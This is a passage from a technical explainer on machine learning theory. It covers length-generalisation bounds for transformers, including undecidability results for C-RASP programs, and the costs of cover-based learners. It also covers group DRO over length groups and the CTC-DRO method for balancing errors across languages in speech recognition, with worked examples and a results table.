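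With 16 bits, the first term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and about 4.3 billion for a gap of 0.5. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes $v^6$ about $1.6\times10^{28}$, so the bound is too large to help decide how long a real language model's training texts should be. It does show which features of a task call for longer training sequences. In the experiments, the test loss of small transformers trained up to a fixed length levelled off as the test sequences got longer. It levelled off at a lower value after training on longer sequences, and at a higher value for tasks that needed larger parameters or a longer period.

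This bound requires near-agreement on every short sequence. Izzo and colleagues also prove a version for average error, which assumes that tokens are drawn independently. Much like the constrained learner's condition, it requires the average error to be at most $\varepsilon$ at *every* length up to a threshold. The average error at any greater length is then of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an average error of 1% at each training length guarantees at most 10% on longer sequences.

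For deeper transformers, there may be no formula. Yang and colleagues study C-RASP, a small programming language that works by counting symbols and can express the same rules as certain transformers. By their summary, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) found computable bounds for one-layer programs and for a restricted kind of two-layer program. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute a bound for all two-layer programs.

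Their argument starts from equations in whole numbers, such as $x\cdot y=z$. For any system of these equations, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a sequence only if the counts of its symbols solve the system. The system has a solution exactly when the program accepts some sequence. A computable bound on the training length would also limit how long a sequence one has to try before concluding that a program accepts nothing. One could then decide whether a given system has a solution by trying all sequences up to that length, but mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every system.

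There are only finitely many programs of any given size, so a sufficient training length always exists, as in the theorem about $T_0$. But this length grows faster with program size than any computable function. Yang and colleagues show that if the transformer has fixed numerical precision throughout, as real ones do, a length exponential in program size is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

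All these results assume perfect or unlimited information about the short sequences. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) drops that assumption for fixed-precision transformers without position information. It still requires that some model in the class fits perfectly, and it analyses idealised learners that find a model with no training errors.

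They track the trained model and the correct one together as both read a sequence. Because of the fixed precision, the pair moves through a limited number of internal states and never returns to one it has left. Let $C$ be an upper bound on the number of moves. In a sequence of random symbols from an alphabet of size $s$, each symbol has a chance of at least $1/s$ of causing the next move, until no more are possible. Some disagreements appear only after the last move, so short sequences rarely reveal them. After training on $n$ random sequences of length up to $T$, the error at any length from $T$ upwards is, with high probability, at most

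$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{n\,a(T)},$$

where $B$ grows with the size of the models and $a(T)$ is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $T$ tries with a success rate of $1/s$.

With two symbols and $C=10$, $a(T)$ is the probability of at least ten heads in $T$ coin tosses. That is 1 in 1,024 for $T=10$, about 59% for $T=20$ and over 99.9% for $T=40$. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the number of sequences needed by a factor of about 600. Doubling it again reduces the number by a further factor of only 1.7, while each sequence is twice as long. Below length 10, the bound gives no guarantee. Henry and colleagues report that their experiments support the predicted advantage of longer training sequences.

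The guarantee covers each longer length separately, but the training condition pools all lengths up to $T$. With two symbols, about half of these sequences have length exactly $T$, so the longest sequences dominate the training set. By this account, collecting some longer examples can matter more than equalising the error over the lengths already in the data.

### Too many candidates to check

The constrained learner has to test every candidate in the cover, and covers are enormous. Suppose the allowed parameters fill a ball of radius $r$ in $D$ dimensions, and each candidate covers a ball of radius $\eta$ around it. One small ball has a fraction $(\eta/r)^D$ of the large ball's volume, so the cover needs at least $(r/\eta)^D$ candidates. With only ten parameters and a ratio of 100, this is

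$$100^{10}=10^{20}.$$

Testing a billion candidates per second would take over 3,000 years. A network with a million parameters would need at least $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ candidates at the same ratio.

Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that the search is intractable. They suggest that a method based on group DRO might be practical and generalise better to longer sequences than ordinary training. Group DRO would replace the search with gradient steps and one weight per length. It would lose the guarantee because neural network losses aren't convex. It would also need regularisation if the network could fit every training length.

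Their experiments don't test the suggestion. They trained four types of model on sequences of up to ten items by minimising the ordinary total risk, using correct answers generated by a random model of the same type. The squared error stayed between about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$ on longer sequences. This supports their results for tightly restricted models, but the total risk was already so small that the error could not have been large at any single length.

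A brief literature search in October 2026 found no later experiment that trains for the worst length and then measures accuracy on longer sequences. Two papers come fairly close. *Length-Aware Adversarial Training for Variable-Length Trajectories* (2026) groups training sequences by length and draws each batch from a single group. It picks groups at their ordinary frequencies, so a length with a high error gets no extra weight. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) studies a form of reinforcement learning that ignores a response if its probability has changed too much since the last update. It lets the permitted change depend on the response's length and examines how evenly responses of different lengths pass this test. This evens out how often training uses each length, but not the model's accuracy across lengths.

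### When longer recordings have higher losses

Using group DRO with length groups also requires losses that are comparable across lengths. If the loss is summed over tokens, a 200-token sequence has about twice the loss of a 100-token one even when the model predicts both equally well. The adversary would then favour the longest sequences however well the model predicts them.

In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found this problem in speech recognition, with languages as the groups. Their models are trained with a loss called *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC). The model divides a recording into short frames and gives each frame a probability for every character and for a blank. Choosing one character or blank per frame gives a series, which becomes text after merging adjacent repeats and then removing the blanks. The probability of a transcript is the sum of the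 probabilities of all the series that produce it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

Suppose the transcript is the single letter *a*, and in every frame the model assigns probability 0.5 to *a* and 0.4 to the blank. With two frames, three series produce the right transcript: *a* twice, *a* then blank, and blank then *a*. Their probabilities add up to $0.25+0.20+0.20=0.65$, for a loss of 0.43. With four frames, ten series produce it, but their total probability is about 0.41, for a loss of 0.89. The loss roughly doubles, even though the model is equally confident in each frame and its most likely character is always right.

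In Bartelds and colleagues' data, Spanish had many long recordings and therefore high losses. Group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was one of the languages the models recognised best. Losses also differ because some languages' recordings are inherently harder to predict. Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not solve the problem. Subtracting the best attainable loss would require a good estimate of it, which is hard to get for speech.

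CTC-DRO makes two corrections. First, it builds every batch from one language, with a fixed total duration of about 50 seconds, and adds up the losses in the batch instead of averaging them. Suppose two languages both have a loss of 2 per second of audio, but recordings last 5 seconds in one and 25 seconds in the other. The average loss per recording is 10 in the first language and 50 in the second. But a batch holds ten of the short recordings or two of the long ones, so the summed loss is 100 for both.

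The second correction is to slow the growth of weights that are already large. The new update is

$$q_g^{\text{new}}\ \propto\ q_g\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta L_g}{q_g+\alpha}\right),$$

where $L_g$ is the loss on language $g$ and $\alpha$ is a smoothing constant. If the losses stay fixed, the weights settle where $q_g+\alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$, provided that this makes every weight positive. Take two groups with constant losses of 3 and 1. Standard group DRO ends up with all the weight on the first, but with $\alpha=0.1$ the new rule settles at 0.8 and 0.2. As $\alpha$ grows, the rule approaches the standard one.

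Training therefore no longer minimises the largest group loss. Smoothing also reduces the effect of noise without removing it. In the earlier example with a noisy second group, the smoothed rule with $\alpha=0.1$ balances at about $\theta=0.90$. The first group's loss is then 0.81, compared with 1 under standard group DRO and 0.25 when the noise is subtracted.

Bartelds and colleagues tested the method on five sets of six languages, with one hour of training audio per language. For the first two sets they also used all the available data, which gave most languages more than an hour. They fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R. The table gives the worst language's character error rate as a percentage. This rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many extra characters.

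| Language set | MMS, ordinary | MMS, group DRO | MMS, CTC-DRO | XLS-R, ordinary | XLS-R, group DRO | XLS-R, CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 |
| 1, all data | 67.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 67.5 |
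| 2, all data | 66.9 | 105.4 | 48.1 | 97.2 | 102.9 | 51.4 |

Group DRO had a higher worst-language error than ordinary training in seven of the 14 comparisons, and a higher average error in all of them. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error every time, a relative reduction of between 3% and 47.1% from ordinary training. It also lowered the average error in 13 cases, by up to 32.9%. Ordinary training used the same fixed-duration batches, so the batches alone can't explain CTC-DRO's lower errors. But the researchers selected the final models for both robust methods by their worst-language error on development data, which gives those methods an advantage over ordinary training on this measure.

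The 47.1% improvement comes from XLS-R on the second set with all the data. The additional data raised ordinary training's worst-language error from 68.8% to 97.2%, while CTC-DRO's rose less, from 45.0% to 51.4%. In every such comparison, whatever the method, the worst language did worse with the larger, unbalanced dataset than with the smaller, balanced one.

The two corrections also depend on each other. On the fifth set, removing the fixed-duration losses raised the worst-language error from 57.5% to 84.6% for MMS and from 71.5% to 115.2% for XLS-R. Removing the smoothing instead raised it to 102.1% for MMS and 194.2% for XLS-R. Both removals gave worse results than standard group DRO for both models. One possible reason is that summed losses are larger than averages, so they push the weights to extremes even faster without smoothing.

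With both corrections, the weights in this set stayed fairly even during training, and Japanese, the worst language, always had one of the two largest weights. Under standard group DRO, one language had nearly all the weight for long periods. With 18 languages instead of six and equal amounts of data, CTC-DRO still lowered the worst-language error by about 9% for both models.
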